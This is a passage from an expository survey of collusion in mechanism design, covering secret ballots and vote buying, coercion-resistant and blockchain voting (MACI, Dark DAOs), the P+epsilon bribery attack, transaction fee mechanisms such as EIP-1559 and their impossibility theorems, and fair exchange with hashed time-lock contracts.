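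The classifier is the weak point because Kudva and colleagues' limits take its errors as given, and a ring that knows how the auctioneer sorts bidders has a reason to cause those errors. The limits do allow for colluders who know every bid and every label. The stamp dealers hid their ring even though the auctioneers had no classifier. In the ring's last few years, they sometimes spread their bidding among their usual agent, their own members and professional agents who didn't know the ring existed, so that it would be harder to see.

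## Secret ballots and vote buying

The stamp dealers could hold one another to their agreement because their agent did the bidding. A secret ballot makes a similar agreement between a voter and a briber hard to enforce. The voter can still take the money and vote as the briber wants, but she can't prove how she voted, so he has little reason to pay her.

Suppose a town is voting on whether to build a park or a car park. A developer offers $20 to a voter who prefers the park if she will vote for the car park. If votes are public, he can check hers before he pays. If votes are secret and he pays in advance, she can keep the money and vote for the park. If he promises to pay afterwards, she can vote for the park and say she voted for the car park. *Secret ballot protects incumbency advantage*, a history of the secret ballot's effects in the United States, says that "the vote contract became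 unenforceable".

The town uses a secret ballot so that voters can't prove how they voted. It still has to let them vote for the car park, because some of them honestly want one.

### The price of an election

Votes are cheap to buy when the buyer can check how people voted. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) that a voter who sells her vote gets the whole bribe but bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose 1,001 people vote, the park is worth $50 more than the car park to each of them, and each thinks her vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the result. Voting for the car park costs her 50 cents on average, so she will do it for $1. The developer can buy a majority of 501 votes for $501, and the town loses $50,050.

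Secrecy rules out that deal, but he can still pay voters based on the result, which everyone can see. He could promise 501 voters $51 each if the car park wins. All of them would then prefer the car park and vote for it, even in secret. That would cost him $25,551, about fifty times as much, because he has to compensate them for losing the park, not just for the small chance that their own vote loses it.

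### Paying people to stay at home

Americans once voted by voice or a show of hands, and later on coloured papers that made their votes easy to monitor. The Australian ballot ended this by giving voters a single official paper that listed every candidate and having them mark it in private.

A buyer who can't see how people vote can still see whether they turn up. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) examined turnout in New York State from 1870 to 1916 and systematically analysed newspaper stories about its elections. They were testing the political scientist Philip Converse's claim that turnout fell because the secret ballot had reduced widespread rural corruption. Around the time the secret ballot was introduced, newspapers reported less buying of votes and more paying of people to stay at home. Paying an opponent's supporter to stay at home gains the buyer less, because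 it moves the margin by one vote instead of the two gained when that voter switches sides.

The fall in turnout is poor evidence by itself that secrecy ended vote buying. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) compares elections for governor from 1870 to 1910 under two designs of the new ballot. Turnout fell significantly in states whose ballots grouped candidates by office, but not in states whose ballots listed them in party columns. If secrecy had reduced turnout by ending vote buying, turnout should have fallen under both designs. The newspaper stories are better evidence of what buyers did, though they include only what reporters heard about and editors chose to print.

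Parties can also pay their own supporters to turn out. Nichter (2008), in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying*, suggests that this explains why parties still hand out rewards under a secret ballot. The party doesn't need to see the vote if it already knows which way the person leans.

Other parties cheated in ways that didn't involve the voter. Teorell and Kuo (2017), in *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes*, studied fraud in elections to the US House of Representatives from 1860 to 1930. They found that the Australian ballot reduced vote buying and intimidation but increased fraud in registration and ballot handling, which secrecy doesn't prevent.

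### Chile's landlords

A threat can control a vote, just as a bribe can. In rural Chile, many permanent farm workers, called *inquilinos*, lived on their landlords' estates. Until 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers, so a worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) argues that landlords could control their workers' votes cheaply. A landlord who can't watch his workers all day has to make the job worth keeping, and he can then threaten to fire anyone who votes against his wishes. Parties would find it cheaper to buy votes in bulk from landlords than one by one from independent farmers.

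In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points where *inquilinos* (resident estate workers) were fewer than in the median municipality, and by 30.3 points where they were more numerous. Baland and Robinson attribute the 14.1-point difference to landlords' loss of control over these workers' votes.

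A more detailed analysis compared each municipality with itself over time. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher in municipalities where the ratio of *inquilinos* to voters was 14 points higher. By 1965 this relationship had disappeared. The change was smaller and less certain in the 1961 election, as one might expect if workers needed time to trust the new ballot.

Other things changed along with ballot secrecy. Another law of 1958 banned electoral pacts between parties, the number of registered voters grew, and the new Christian Democratic party was gaining support in the countryside. Some of Baland and Robinson's estimates also lose statistical significance when they let each province follow its own trend. More broadly, Aidt and Jensen's *From Open to Secret Ballot* argues that rising incomes, growing cities and more schooling were already shrinking vote markets in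 Western Europe and the United States, and that these changes helped to bring about ballot reform. But such a general trend doesn't easily explain why the right lost the most support where landlords commanded the most workers.

Bellemare's *Land and Politics* describes a follow-up study that also found that land prices fell by about 26% after the reform in areas where these ties between landlord and worker predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying for the votes that came with the land.

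### Receipts and private moments

Electronic voting makes secrecy harder because voters want to check that a computer has counted their votes. The cryptographer David Chaum designed early systems that gave them a receipt for this purpose. But if a receipt also reveals the vote, a voter can use it to prove to a buyer how she voted. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra therefore proposed a property now usually called receipt-freeness, which means that a voter can't obtain any proof of how she voted, even if she wants it.

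This assumes that she votes where the buyer can't watch, as in a polling booth, though he may question her before and afterwards. It also assumes that the authorities who can link her to her vote don't tell him how she voted.

When people vote from home, a buyer can ask for more than a receipt. He can order the voter not to vote, or he can demand her secret key, the long number that identifies her to the system, and vote in her place. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson defined a stronger property, coercion-resistance, to cover such demands. A system is coercion-resistant if the voter can appear to obey and still vote as she likes, and the coercer can't tell. In their design, she can give the coercer a fake key that looks real, then vote with her real key when she is alone. The system accepts votes cast with the fake key but silently leaves them out of the count.

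The voter needs only one private moment during the voting period, but she must also have received her real key without the coercer learning it. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) points out that the design therefore needs either a trusted party to generate the keys or a protocol that lets the participants generate them together. Both properties protect a voter who has some privacy and officials she can trust.

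### Votes that anyone can check

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Some blockchains run smart contracts, programs that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Groups called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) use these contracts to manage shared funds. A member's voting power is usually proportional to how many of the group's tokens they hold, and DL News reports that most of these votes are public.

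According to Hacking Distributed, an ordinary vote buyer is usually committing a crime, can't check how the voter voted, and can't assure the voter of payment. A smart contract solves the last two problems, and anonymous accounts reduce the legal obstacle. In one scheme that Hacking Distributed implemented, voters deposit their coins in a contract with a fixed program, which casts the coins' votes and then returns the coins with a bribe. Several buyers who have never met can pay into the same pool.

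Some vote buying on blockchains is now an open business. DL News describes bribes as an accepted tool in some financial protocols, such as Curve. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* compares platforms that arrange it, including LobbyFi and Event Horizon, and suggests several ways for organisations to cope with it. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) are more critical, arguing that wealthy minorities accumulate the voting power in DAOs, that the rules reward people for selling their votes, and that coercion is easy.

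### A vote that may not count

In *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, Buterin proposed a way to restore the secret ballot on a public ledger. Each voter registers a public key and keeps the matching secret key. During the vote, anyone can post encrypted messages that only an official called the operator can read. A message either casts a vote or replaces the sender's key with a new one, and it takes effect only if the sender signs it with their current key. At the end, the operator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the count is correct without revealing anything else.

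Suppose our voter secretly replaces her key on Monday. On Tuesday, with the developer watching, she posts a vote for the car park, signed with the old key. She can prove to him what the message contains but not that the key is still valid, and the operator ignores messages signed with a replaced key. On Wednesday she votes for the park with the new key.

A voter could sell the key itself, but the design discourages this too. Each voter puts down a deposit that anyone with her key can take. The buyer also can't be sure of replacing the key before the voter does.

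The operator can read every vote and could sell what he sees, so resistance to bribery depends on his honesty. But even a dishonest operator can neither censor votes nor tamper with the result, according to *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, a specification by WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues for putting the proposal into practice. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes a change that would keep votes private even from a dishonest operator, though protection against collusion would still depend on his honesty.

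Readers of Buterin's proposal found other gaps. One pointed out that a voter who posts the first message can prove that no key change came before it. She can vote, then replace her key with one that nobody holds, and sell the proof that her vote is final. Buterin replied that voting software could change everyone's key as soon as voting opens, or that the operator could post the first messages. Another reader suggested that a buyer could pay to put a camera over the voter's shoulder. Buterin answered that she could vote again from a different computer, and that the scheme would be very useful even if it stopped only bribes that people can arrange entirely online.

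### Dark DAOs

Trusted hardware can let online voters prove how they voted, as a camera does in a voting booth. Some processors have a sealed area that can prove to a distant person which program is running inside it. If the owner alters the program, the proof fails. Companies use such chips to stop customers from copying rented films.

Hacking Distributed describes how a vote buyer could use such a chip. The seller keeps her coins in a wallet that runs inside the chip. The wallet lets her spend them as usual, but it votes only as the buyer has specified. The chip proves to the buyer that she can't vote otherwise, and proves to her that the buyer can't take her coins. If the wallet created her key and has never shown it to her, Buterin's scheme doesn't help, because she can't secretly sign a key change.

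The buyers can run their side on the same kind of hardware, which hides how many people have joined and how much money is behind the attack. Hacking Distributed calls such a hidden cartel a Dark DAO. The cartel could wait until it controlled enough votes to win, and refund everyone if it never did, so outsiders wouldn't learn of a failed attempt.

In 2018 there were practical obstacles. Intel, which made the best-known chips of this kind, would have had to license the program, and researchers kept finding ways to break into the sealed area. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) later presented a working prototype that used trusted hardware on one blockchain, Oasis Sapphire, to attack votes on another, Ethereum. The paper calls Dark DAOs "a realistic future concern".

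One reply is to make voters prove, when they register, that they know their own keys. Buterin suggests doing this in person. The voter splits her private key into two numbers that add up to it, publishes a scrambled version of each, and brings each number in its own sealed envelope. An official opens one envelope, checks that the number matches its scrambled version, and checks that the two scrambled versions combine to match her public key. Someone who doesn't know the key can prepare one correct envelope but not both, so the official catches her half the time. After ten rounds with fresh envelopes, her chance of passing is 1 in 1,024.

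Buterin also suggests signature methods too complicated for trusted hardware to handle easily, but these would only raise the buyer's costs. Hacking Distributed proposes more trusted hardware, this time to guarantee that the voter has seen her key. The official with the envelopes and the maker of the chip are both authorities that everyone has to trust, which blockchain voting was meant to avoid. Voters who know their keys can also still sell them, so the deposit and the possibility of a secret key change are still needed to discourage sales.

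### A bribe that costs nothing

The schemes so far assume that the buyer pays for the votes he gets. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that can succeed at no cost to the briber.

Its target is a method for telling a blockchain about the outside world. Participants vote on whether a statement is true, and everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward, *P*. If each participant expects the others to be truthful, each does best by being truthful too. Suppose the statement is false and *P* is $10. An attacker who wants the system to record it as true promises $11 to anyone who votes "true", but only if "false" wins. The extra dollar is the epsilon, the mathematician's name for a small amount. A voter's payoffs are now these:

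| | She votes "false" | She votes "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote "false"** | $10 | $11 from the attacker |
| **Most others vote "true"** | $0 | $10 |

Voting "true" is better in both rows, so voters do best by helping the attacker even if they expect him to fail. If everyone reasons this way, "true" wins, the system pays the rewards, and the attacker owes nothing. He still has to convince voters that he would pay. With 101 voters, he might owe $11 to as many as 50 of them, so he needs $550 that they can see, perhaps locked in a smart contract.

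The table leaves out the case in which one vote decides the result. A reader called Woett, commenting on DanielVarga's post *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015), doubted that voting "true" could be dominant, since a dominant strategy seemed to imply a single equilibrium. The doubt is partly justified, because voting "true" is never worse for anyone but isn't always strictly better. Suppose three of five voters say "false", which is the correct answer, and two say "true". The three get $10 each from the system, and the two get $11 each from the attacker. If one of the three switches, "true" wins and she still gets $10, so she gains nothing. If one of the two switches, she loses a dollar. This is therefore an equilibrium in which the correct answer wins and the attacker pays $22.

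Buterin considers whether voters could deliberately aim for such a split, for example by choosing at random with suitable odds. He concludes that this would probably fail, because each voter would do better by always voting "true". An opposing briber who needs an honest answer might have more success by promising $11 to anyone who votes "false" if "true" wins. Each voter would then do best by joining the losing side, so "true" would no longer be dominant. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* also argues that even the basic voting game may be somewhat resistant to the attack.

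A deposit is a simpler defence. Suppose each voter puts down $1,000 and forfeits it if she is on the losing side of a close vote. To make voting "true" the dominant strategy, the attacker must promise each voter more than $1,010, and with 101 voters he must show he has over $50,500. He still pays nothing if he wins. As with the fines in the prisoner's dilemma, the designer can raise the necessary bribe but can't make it infinite.

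A secret ballot would stop the attacker from knowing whom to compensate. But here the system pays people according to how they voted, so it needs access to their votes, and a visible reward would show the attacker how each person voted.

Buterin applies the same reasoning to Bitcoin. Its miners, who add new entries to the ledger, at the time earned 25 bitcoins for each block of entries on the winning version and nothing for work on a losing one. An attacker trying to spend the same coins twice could start a rival version and promise 25.01 bitcoins per block to miners who backed it and lost. Each miner would then earn more by backing the rival, whichever version won, and if the rival won, the attacker would pay nothing. Buterin acknowledges that Bitcoin has survived despite this flaw, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of winning. Researchers have since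 built bribery contracts aimed at Ethereum's validators, who vote on which version of its ledger to accept.

### Individuals and coalitions

Truthful voting was an equilibrium before the attacker arrived, but only in the sense that no voter could gain by lying alone. Suppose 60 of the 101 voters have bet on "true". If they all vote "true", they form the majority, collect the usual $10 each and win their bets. The votes would not reveal that they had colluded. The Ethereum Foundation's *Subjectivity Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) gives the example of a vote that splits 80 to 20. The 80% may be honest and the 20% bribed, or the other way round, and the protocol receives the same votes in both cases.

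In *Coordination, Good and Bad*, Buterin argues that this problem is general. Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium if each player chooses alone and may choose at random. But when players can act in groups, some games have an empty core, meaning that for every outcome, some group could do better by acting together.

His example is a game in which any majority can seize a fixed prize and divide it. With three players, the shares might change like this:

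| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **A and B exclude C** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **C wins A over** | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **B wins C over** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both members of each new majority do better than they did before, and the process can go on forever because no division of the prize can stop it. A and B have no reason to take the prize only if their shares already add up to all of it, and the same is true of B and C, and of A and C. Adding the three conditions counts each share twice, so twice the prize would have to equal at least three times the prize, which is impossible.

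Spreading power among many people makes it harder for a majority to meet and agree, but a briber can deal with each person separately. Newman shows in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that small miners can be cheap to bribe, because each barely affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage if it does. Austgen and colleagues also warn that the risk of systematic bribery can grow as a DAO becomes more decentralised.

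Buterin doesn't think any set of rules can withstand every coalition unless people also respond to attacks. He wants designers to make harmful agreements hard to keep, as the secret ballot does, and to make it easy for victims to respond together. On a blockchain, the victims can copy the ledger and carry on without the attackers. Users of the Steem blockchain did this after a hostile takeover attempt, starting a new chain called Hive and deleting most of the coins used to vote for the takeover. Buterin says the hard part is getting everyone who objects to move to the same copy.

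## Transaction fees on blockchains

Bitcoin's miners choose whose transactions go into the ledger, as well as which version of the ledger to extend. Each block of new transactions has a maximum size. In 2021 Bitcoin processed about five transactions a second and Ethereum about fifteen, far fewer than people wanted to make. Users therefore bid for space in a block, under rules called a transaction fee mechanism. The block producer, who assembles the block, runs the auction.

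Bitcoin and Ethereum both began with a first-price auction, so users had a reason to bid less than a place in a block was worth to them and had to guess how much less. In a second-price auction, they could bid the full amount it was worth to them, but only if the auctioneer was honest.

### An auctioneer who can bid

*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example of a block with room for three transactions. The three highest bidders get in, and each pays the lowest of the three winning bids, because the ledger doesn't record losing bids. If the top bids are 10, 8 and 3, the block producer collects 3 × 3 = 9. But he can replace the lowest bidder's transaction with a fake one of his own that bids 8. The two real users then pay him 8 each, for a total of 16, and the fake costs him nothing because he pays its fee to himself.

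The producer can also use an accomplice. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) describes a version of the auction in which the lowest bid in the block sets the price but doesn't win. The producer, as auctioneer, can ask that bidder to raise her bid to just below the next one, and share the extra revenue with her. In the bidding ring of two, the winner also paid the loser, but to bid low.

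A smart contract can bind colluding parties to their deal. Researchers worry more about deals between block producers and users than about rings of users, because the big producers are well known and easy to find, while users come and go.

The producer decides which transactions go into the block and can add his own, but the protocol (the rules in the network's software) then determines what each user pays and who receives the money.

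### How EIP-1559 works

On 5 August 2021 Ethereum replaced its first-price auction with EIP-1559 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559), a scheme proposed by Buterin.

1. The protocol sets a base fee for each unit of space. A transaction that doesn't pay it can't go into the block.
2. The base fee depends only on earlier blocks. Each block has a target size and may grow to twice that. After a block of the maximum size the base fee rises by 12.5%, after an empty block it falls by 12.5%, and other sizes change it proportionally. A block at the target size leaves it unchanged.
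3. Each user names a tip for the producer and a cap on her total payment. She pays the base fee plus the tip, or the cap if that is lower.
4. The protocol burns the base fee, which means that it destroys the coins. The producer receives the rest.

Suppose the base fee is 10 and a user offers a tip of 1 with a cap of 15. She pays 11, of which the protocol burns 10 and the producer gets 1. If the base fee rises to 14.5, she pays 15 and the producer gets 0.5. If the base fee goes above 15, she has to wait.

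The ledger doesn't record users who found the price too high, so the protocol estimates demand from the size of past blocks. When the estimate is about right, blocks have room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, and a small tip is enough to get a transaction included, so users face something close to a posted price.

### Why the fee has to burn

Suppose the base fee is 10 and a user values a place in the block at 6, so she would normally stay out. Assume the block has room for her transaction and adding it costs the producer nothing.

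If the producer kept the base fee, he could offer her a private refund of 5. She would pay 10 on the ledger, get 5 back and gain 1, while he would gain 5. The official price would still be 10, but anyone could negotiate a lower one.

Burning changes this because a refund would have to come out of the producer's own pocket. Payments between the two cancel out, so their joint gain is the value of the place to her minus whatever the protocol burns:

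| Share of the base fee burned | Value to the user | Amount burned | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Half** | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **All** | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Whenever the producer and a user have a positive joint gain, some refund makes both better off. If the protocol burns a share *b* of a base fee *r*, the producer can profitably include any user whose value is between *br* and *r*. This range disappears only if the protocol burns the whole fee.

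Burning would have the opposite effect in a first-price auction. Suppose the protocol burned half of every bid. A user who would otherwise bid 6 could bid one cent on the ledger and pay the producer 4 privately. The user would save nearly 2, and the producer would get 4 instead of 3. EIP-1559 avoids this because earlier blocks determine the base fee, so the user and producer can't shrink the burn by lowering the bid. Roughgarden notes that instead of burning the money, the protocol could share it among the producers of later blocks, as long as none goes to the producer of the current one.

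### Three requirements

Researchers generally want a fee mechanism to meet three conditions. Incentive compatibility for users means that each user has a dominant strategy, usually bidding truthfully, if the producer follows the rules. Incentive compatibility for producers means that, whatever the bids, a producer who cares only about revenue from the current block does best by choosing transactions as the rules intend and adding no fake ones.

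The third condition concerns collusion, and there are two main versions of it. Roughgarden calls a mechanism off-chain-agreement proof if the producer and all the users together can't improve on what they would get through ordinary bidding. More exactly, there must be some bidding rule, under which each user looks only at her own value and never pays more than it, that maximises their joint payoff. Leaving aside the producer's costs, that payoff is

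the sum of (*v* − *q*) over all transactions in the block,

where *v* is a transaction's value to its user and *q* is the amount burned for it.

Chung and Shi's version, side-contract proofness, applies to smaller groups. A mechanism is *c*-side-contract proof if the producer and up to *c* users can't raise their combined payoff by departing from honest behaviour, whatever the other users bid. Roughgarden's condition prevents the participants from jointly taking money from the protocol, while Chung and Shi's also prevents some of them from profiting at the expense of the rest.

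EIP-1559 meets all these conditions when everyone willing to pay the base fee fits into the block. When demand jumps, users compete through their tips, and the mechanism turns back into a first-price auction. Fixing the tip would make truthful bidding optimal again, but the bids would no longer show which users value a place most, and those users would have a reason to pay the producer privately. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) reports that about 2.3% of the blocks Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024 were full (5,840 of 256,595).

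### The impossibility results

Roughgarden conjectured that no mechanism could always meet all three conditions. Chung and Shi proved two related theorems, both of which cover randomized mechanisms.

The first concerns revenue. If a mechanism is incentive compatible for users and side-contract proof against the producer and a single user, it must pay the producer nothing. This holds for any block size, with or without burning. (Producers can still earn their fixed reward for each block.)

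The second theorem adds the assumption that block size is finite, so more users may want a place than the block can hold. Under this assumption, the only mechanism with both properties is the trivial one, which never confirms a transaction. Neither theorem assumes incentive compatibility for producers.

The proof is fairly short when nothing is random. Incentive compatibility for users implies that each user faces a threshold price *p*, set by the other bids. If she bids above *p*, her transaction is included and she pays *p*. If she bids below it, her transaction is left out and she pays nothing. Changing her bid without crossing *p* makes no difference to her. Such a change can't affect the producer's revenue either, because otherwise the two of them could pick whichever bid earned him more and share the gain.

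Revenue can't jump at *p* either. Suppose the producer earned 5 more when a user bid *p* than when that user bid slightly less. A user whose value was one cent below *p* could then bid *p*, lose a cent and earn the producer 5. A jump the other way would create a similar deal with a user whose value was slightly above *p*. So no user's bid affects revenue, and lowering the bids to zero one at a time leaves it unchanged. Nobody pays anything once every bid is zero, so revenue must have been zero from the start.

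Suppose that, for some set of bids, the mechanism confirms a user who bids 10. Add more users than the block can hold, each of whom values a place at 11. At least one of them is left out. She can ask the producer to ignore the other added users and treat her as the user who bid 10. She then gets in, pays at most 10 and gains at least 1. The producer loses nothing by agreeing, because the first theorem requires that he earn nothing whichever transactions he picks, so even a small bribe would persuade him. Their deal breaks side-contract proofness, so a mechanism with that property can't confirm anyone.

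This left open whether Roughgarden's weaker condition was achievable. Chung and colleagues proved that, with finite blocks, no non-trivial mechanism in which users are meant to bid truthfully can be incentive compatible for both users and block producers while also being off-chain-agreement proof. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, independently proved this for mechanisms that don't use randomness.

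The fake bid from Roughgarden's example reappears in the simplest version of the proof, where truthful bidding must also maximise the joint payoff. The users with the highest values must win, or the group could do better by swapping bids. Incentive compatibility for users makes the winners pay the highest losing bid, and the producer can raise that price by adding a fake bid just above it. This version of the proof does need incentive compatibility for producers, because a second-price auction without burning meets the other two conditions.

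The impossibility result also depends on the restriction to truthful bids. Chung and colleagues built a mechanism, which they call contrived, that meets all three conditions by asking users to bid in one range when they act alone and in another when everyone colludes. The impossibility extends to untruthful mechanisms if the bidding rule that is best for individuals must also be best for the whole group.

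All these theorems assume that a fake bid costs nothing if it doesn't win. On Bitcoin, a user can't withdraw a transaction once it is public, so a later block may include it and the user would then pay the fee. Chung and Shi designed an auction that meets all three conditions if cheaters expect to pay later for fake bids that lose. The number of transactions the auction can confirm falls toward zero as that expected cost does.

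### Letting a committee run the auction

*What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?* (Shi, Chung and Wu, 2022) replaces the single producer with a committee. Its members use multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets them calculate the auction's result together without first seeing one another's inputs. No member can pick the winners or see the other bids before bidding. Members can still submit fake bids, and users can still choose not to take part.

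The committee can run an auction with a posted price. Everyone who bids at least that price enters a draw for the available places, the winners pay the price, and the protocol burns all of it. This is incentive compatible for users and producers, and side-contract proof against any share of the committee colluding with one user. The guarantee would hold even if the bids leaked, because it comes from removing the power to choose winners.

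It fails when two users collude. Suppose two users value a single place at 50 and 10, and the price is 10. If both enter, the first has an even chance of gaining 40, and the second gains nothing either way. Their joint gain averages 20, but it rises to 40 if the second stays out. Shi and colleagues prove that no auction run this way can have all three properties once a coalition may include two users, unless nobody gains anything from the auction. Cryptography doesn't remove the zero-revenue result either.

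Having a committee run the auction does help if the designer tolerates small gains from cheating. With a single producer and *k* places in a block, if cheating can never gain more than ε, the total benefit can't exceed roughly *k*³ε (ignoring logarithmic factors), however much users value a place. A committee can run an auction whose total benefit grows with those values.

In *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, Zhang, Park and Wu (2026) try to protect other participants from profitable deals rather than prevent the deals. Their condition, rational-harm proofness, requires that nobody can hurt an honest participant without becoming worse off. With a single producer, no mechanism can combine this protection against a coalition of the producer and one user with positive revenue and both kinds of incentive compatibility, although any three of these four properties are possible. A randomized auction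 run by a committee of at least three, with fewer than half its members dishonest, can achieve all four. A coalition may still profit under this auction, but not by harming honest participants.

### One enforcement regime or several

Lancashire (2026), in *Beyond Hurwicz*, argues that impossibility theorems like these apply more narrowly than they seem to. In his view, they share the premise that all strategic interaction takes place under a single enforcement regime. But people using a blockchain can also deal with each other privately, and there they must rely on trust.

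In Lancashire's example, Alice asks Bob to cooperate in a way that lowers the network's security. If Bob trusts her even though the protocol could have protected him, the protocol is providing more security than he needs. If he refuses, he still values the protection. Lancashire thinks a mechanism with repeated rounds could use such choices to adjust its level of enforcement, without asking anyone how trusting they are. He offers a blockchain called Saito as an example.

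The theorems about fees don't rely on the assumption he describes, at least if it is taken literally. Roughgarden's definition of an off-chain agreement includes private transfers between users and the producer. Chung and Shi assume that contracts outside the auction enforce the division of the gains. The trouble arises because participants can use both the protocol and a side contract, each of which enforces its own rules. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) models the private arrangement as a second mechanism, the "collusion contract", with its own equilibrium.

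A narrower version of the objection is more persuasive. Adding up a coalition's payoffs assumes that its members will share the gains as agreed, but Bob has to worry that Alice is lying. If private deals often fail for lack of trust, a mechanism could be safe in practice without being side-contract proof.

Lancashire also complains that researchers misuse the revelation principle to reduce a process with many rounds to a single auction. This principle lets a designer replace certain mechanisms with equivalent ones in which everyone reports truthfully. Chung and colleagues do consider only mechanisms in which users bid once, but within that class they prove the principle for side-contract proofness and show that it can fail for off-chain-agreement proofness. Their theorems therefore leave open whether a mechanism with many rounds could do better.

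Lancashire doesn't show that a mechanism can make defection impossible. He gives no equilibrium proofs because, he argues, modelling trust as a measurable quantity would destroy the effect he is describing. He calls this "a methodological boundary, not an absence of rigor", and says his account of Saito isn't meant to prove it secure. Without such proofs, it is hard to tell whether a user and a block producer could profit from a private deal on Saito. He wants to judge mechanisms by whether anyone can gain from manipulating enforcement without bearing an irreversible cost. A mechanism could pass that test and still fail the three conditions in the theorems.

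### What the code prevents

Under EIP-1559, a block producer can't keep the base fees paid in his own block, admit a transaction that doesn't pay the base fee, or change what the protocol charges for a given set of transactions. This is regimentation, so bribing him to do any of these things is pointless.

The block producer can still insert fake transactions, but each one now costs him the base fee, which the protocol burns. He can also leave out a user's transaction if someone else pays him more than the user's tip. Such bribes can endanger swaps that depend on getting a transaction into the ledger before a deadline.

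Producers can also collude with each other. If they all keep their blocks small, the base fee falls and users have more left over for tips. But each producer earns more by filling its own block, so the cartel faces a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The designer wants to keep the producers from cooperating, just as antitrust law is meant to keep sellers from colluding. Roughgarden wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet observed persistent, harmful collusion among producers on Bitcoin or Ethereum.

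Even the burn lasts only as long as the network runs the software that carries it out. Ethereum introduced it through a hard fork, a coordinated switch to new rules that are incompatible with the old ones. By then, Ethereum had made about a dozen such switches since 2015. Another could give the base fee to producers if enough of the people who run the software adopted it, though no producer could make that change alone.

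## Exchanges that complete fully or not at all

A ledger's software can also hold two people's property until both have delivered, which helps strangers trade. Suppose Alice and Bob have never met and want to swap goods by post. Whoever sends first risks the other keeping both items. Computer scientists call a procedure that prevents this a fair exchange. Either each person gets what the other promised, or neither gets anything.

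The usual solution is a third party who collects both items before handing either over. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two anonymous people who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same moment. They can send signed identity cards to someone who forwards both, but they have to trust that person. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner reduced the third party's work with an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, which involves the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. But *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that the problem has no solution unless the participants include one whom all the others trust in advance.

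### Someone always learns the result first

Better cryptography can't fix this, because the cheat only has to stop participating. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) proved a related theorem about two computers that exchange messages to try to agree on a random result.

Suppose Alice picks heads or tails at random and sends Bob her choice in encrypted form, so that she can't change it later. Bob announces his own random choice, and Alice then sends the key. If the two choices match, the result is heads, and otherwise it is tails. Neither can influence the result by choosing cleverly, but Alice knows it before Bob does. If she wants heads and sees tails, she can stop replying. Bob then has to settle on a result without her. If he tosses his own coin, it comes up heads half the time, so Alice gets heads with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

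They can reduce her advantage by repeating the procedure and taking the majority result. Quitting then lets Alice replace only one bad toss with a fresh one, which rarely changes the majority. With *r* rounds, the bias, meaning the distance of the probability from 1/2, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*r*. But Cleve proved that no protocol can remove it. If honest computers always agree on the result, some cheat can achieve a bias of at least

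1/(8*r* + 2).

With ten rounds, that is 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points.

The proof uses each computer's fallback, which is the result it would output if the other quit at a given step. Before the computers exchange any messages, their fallbacks are independent, so they can't reliably match unless both are already biased. By the end they always match, so at some step in between, one computer's fallback must become noticeably more closely tied to the other's. Suppose Alice is about to send the message that causes this. If she likes her own fallback, she sends the message and then quits, so that Bob's is likely to match it. If she doesn't, she quits at once and leaves him with his older fallback. In both cases she runs the honest program and deviates only by stopping it early.

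Fair exchange is impossible between two such computers for the same reason. If Alice and Bob could swap random bits so that either both learned the other's bit or neither learned anything, they could combine the bits into a fair coin toss. Cleve extended his result to larger groups in which at least half the members may cheat. When fewer than half may cheat, known protocols can make the bias negligible. This gives some hope for blockchains, which replace the trusted person with a large group that is supposed to be mostly honest.

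### One secret and two deadlines

A smart contract can replace the third party. *FairSwap*, a protocol for selling digital goods, uses one to settle disputes between buyer and seller. Swapping coins on two different blockchains is harder, because a contract on one can't normally access data on the other. The standard solution is the hashed time-lock contract (HTLC), which Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues (2020) describe and then attack in *MAD-HTLC*.

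This kind of exchange relies on a hash function, which anyone can use to turn a number into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover the number from its fingerprint. Suppose that on Monday Alice wants to swap 100 red coins for Bob's 100 blue coins, and each kind of coin has its own ledger.

1. Alice picks a secret number and locks her red coins in a contract that shows its hash. Bob can take them if he supplies the secret before noon on Wednesday. After that, Alice can take them back.
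2. Bob checks her contract and locks his blue coins in a similar one with the same hash. Alice can take them if she supplies the secret before noon on Tuesday. After that, Bob can take them back.
3. Alice takes the blue coins, which publishes the secret on the blue ledger.
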